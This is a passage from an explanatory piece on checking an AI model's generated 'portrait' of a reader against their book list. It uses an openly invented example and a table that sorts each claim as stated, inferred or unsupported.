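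In some systems, editing a user's profile may have no effect on the recommendations. In the film recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt, rewriting a romance fan's profile as a crime fan's left the rankings almost unchanged. They then altered the model's internal numbers directly until a separate test classified the user as a crime fan with near certainty. The average rank of crime films still moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

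Editing one detail of a profile rarely disturbs the rest of the text. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested adding or removing one colour or type of clothing in profiles of H&M shoppers, and two model judges found the rest of the profile intact in more than 98 per cent of cases. But a user can have a correct profile that has no effect on the recommendations. Even when an edit does change them, it shows only that the user has some control, not that the profile was accurate before or is now.

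### The checks on one portrait

Here is an invented portrait of the reader with 96 crime novels, 48 histories, 36 fantasy novels, 24 self-help books, 24 classics and 12 books of poetry:

> You have read about a hundred crime novels, more than any other kind of book. You return to poetry year after year. Your choice of history books shows a fascination with states that collapse. When life gets hard, you escape into fantasy. You distrust easy answers. Few people read as widely as you do.

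The reader asks the model to name the books behind each sentence, counts them in a spreadsheet, and generates five new portraits from shuffled lists. A friend lends their own list for comparison. The results below are also invented.

| Claim | What the checks find | Label | What the reader keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a hundred crime novels | The spreadsheet counts 96 | Stated | "You logged 96 crime novels among 240 books." |
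| Poetry year after year | 12 titles, in nine of the ten years; in two of five new portraits | Stated | "You logged poetry in nine of the ten years." |
| Fascination with collapse | The model cites 16 histories, but only 11 fit; the friend's list has 10 out of 45 | Inferred | "Eleven of your 48 histories are about states that collapsed." |
| Escape into fantasy | 36 titles; in all five new portraits | Inferred, and false | "You read 36 fantasy novels to your child." |
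| Distrust of easy answers | A rival portrait uses the same crime novels to argue the opposite | Unsupported | Nothing |
| Reads more widely than most | The model has no data on other readers | Unsupported | Nothing |

The sentence about fantasy passes nearly every check. The books exist, the count is right and the claim appears in all five new portraits, but the reader can tell it is wrong because they know who chose the books and why. The sentence about poetry is true, yet it appears in only two of the five. Keeping only the claims that appear every time would therefore have kept the wrong sentence.

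The friend's list is useful for judging the histories. The reader's eleven books on the subject make up 23 per cent of their histories, and the same subject makes up 22 per cent of the friend's, though the friend has never mentioned it. The reader can therefore drop the word "fascination", but they can't rule out a mild interest, because one friend is a poor sample of the public.

The rival portrait, "You like a mystery that someone solves by the last page", is at least as plausible as "You distrust easy answers". The reader may feel that both are true, and the list gives no reason to prefer either.

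Finally, the reader adds one line to the prompt, "The fantasy was for my daughter", and asks again in a new chat with memory off. If the new portrait drops the claim about escaping into fantasy, the model is using the correction. If the portrait is part of a memory profile, the reader should also ask for a book recommendation a week later and check whether the model suggests books about dragons.

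Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on other tasks. Nobody appears to have tested whether the whole procedure gives people a more accurate view of themselves, or whether they would finish it. If someone is reading a portrait for fun, it is probably enough to count the books and ask which ones support the most flattering sentence. An employer or insurer can't use the full procedure, because the step that exposed the fantasy claim needed the reader to take part.
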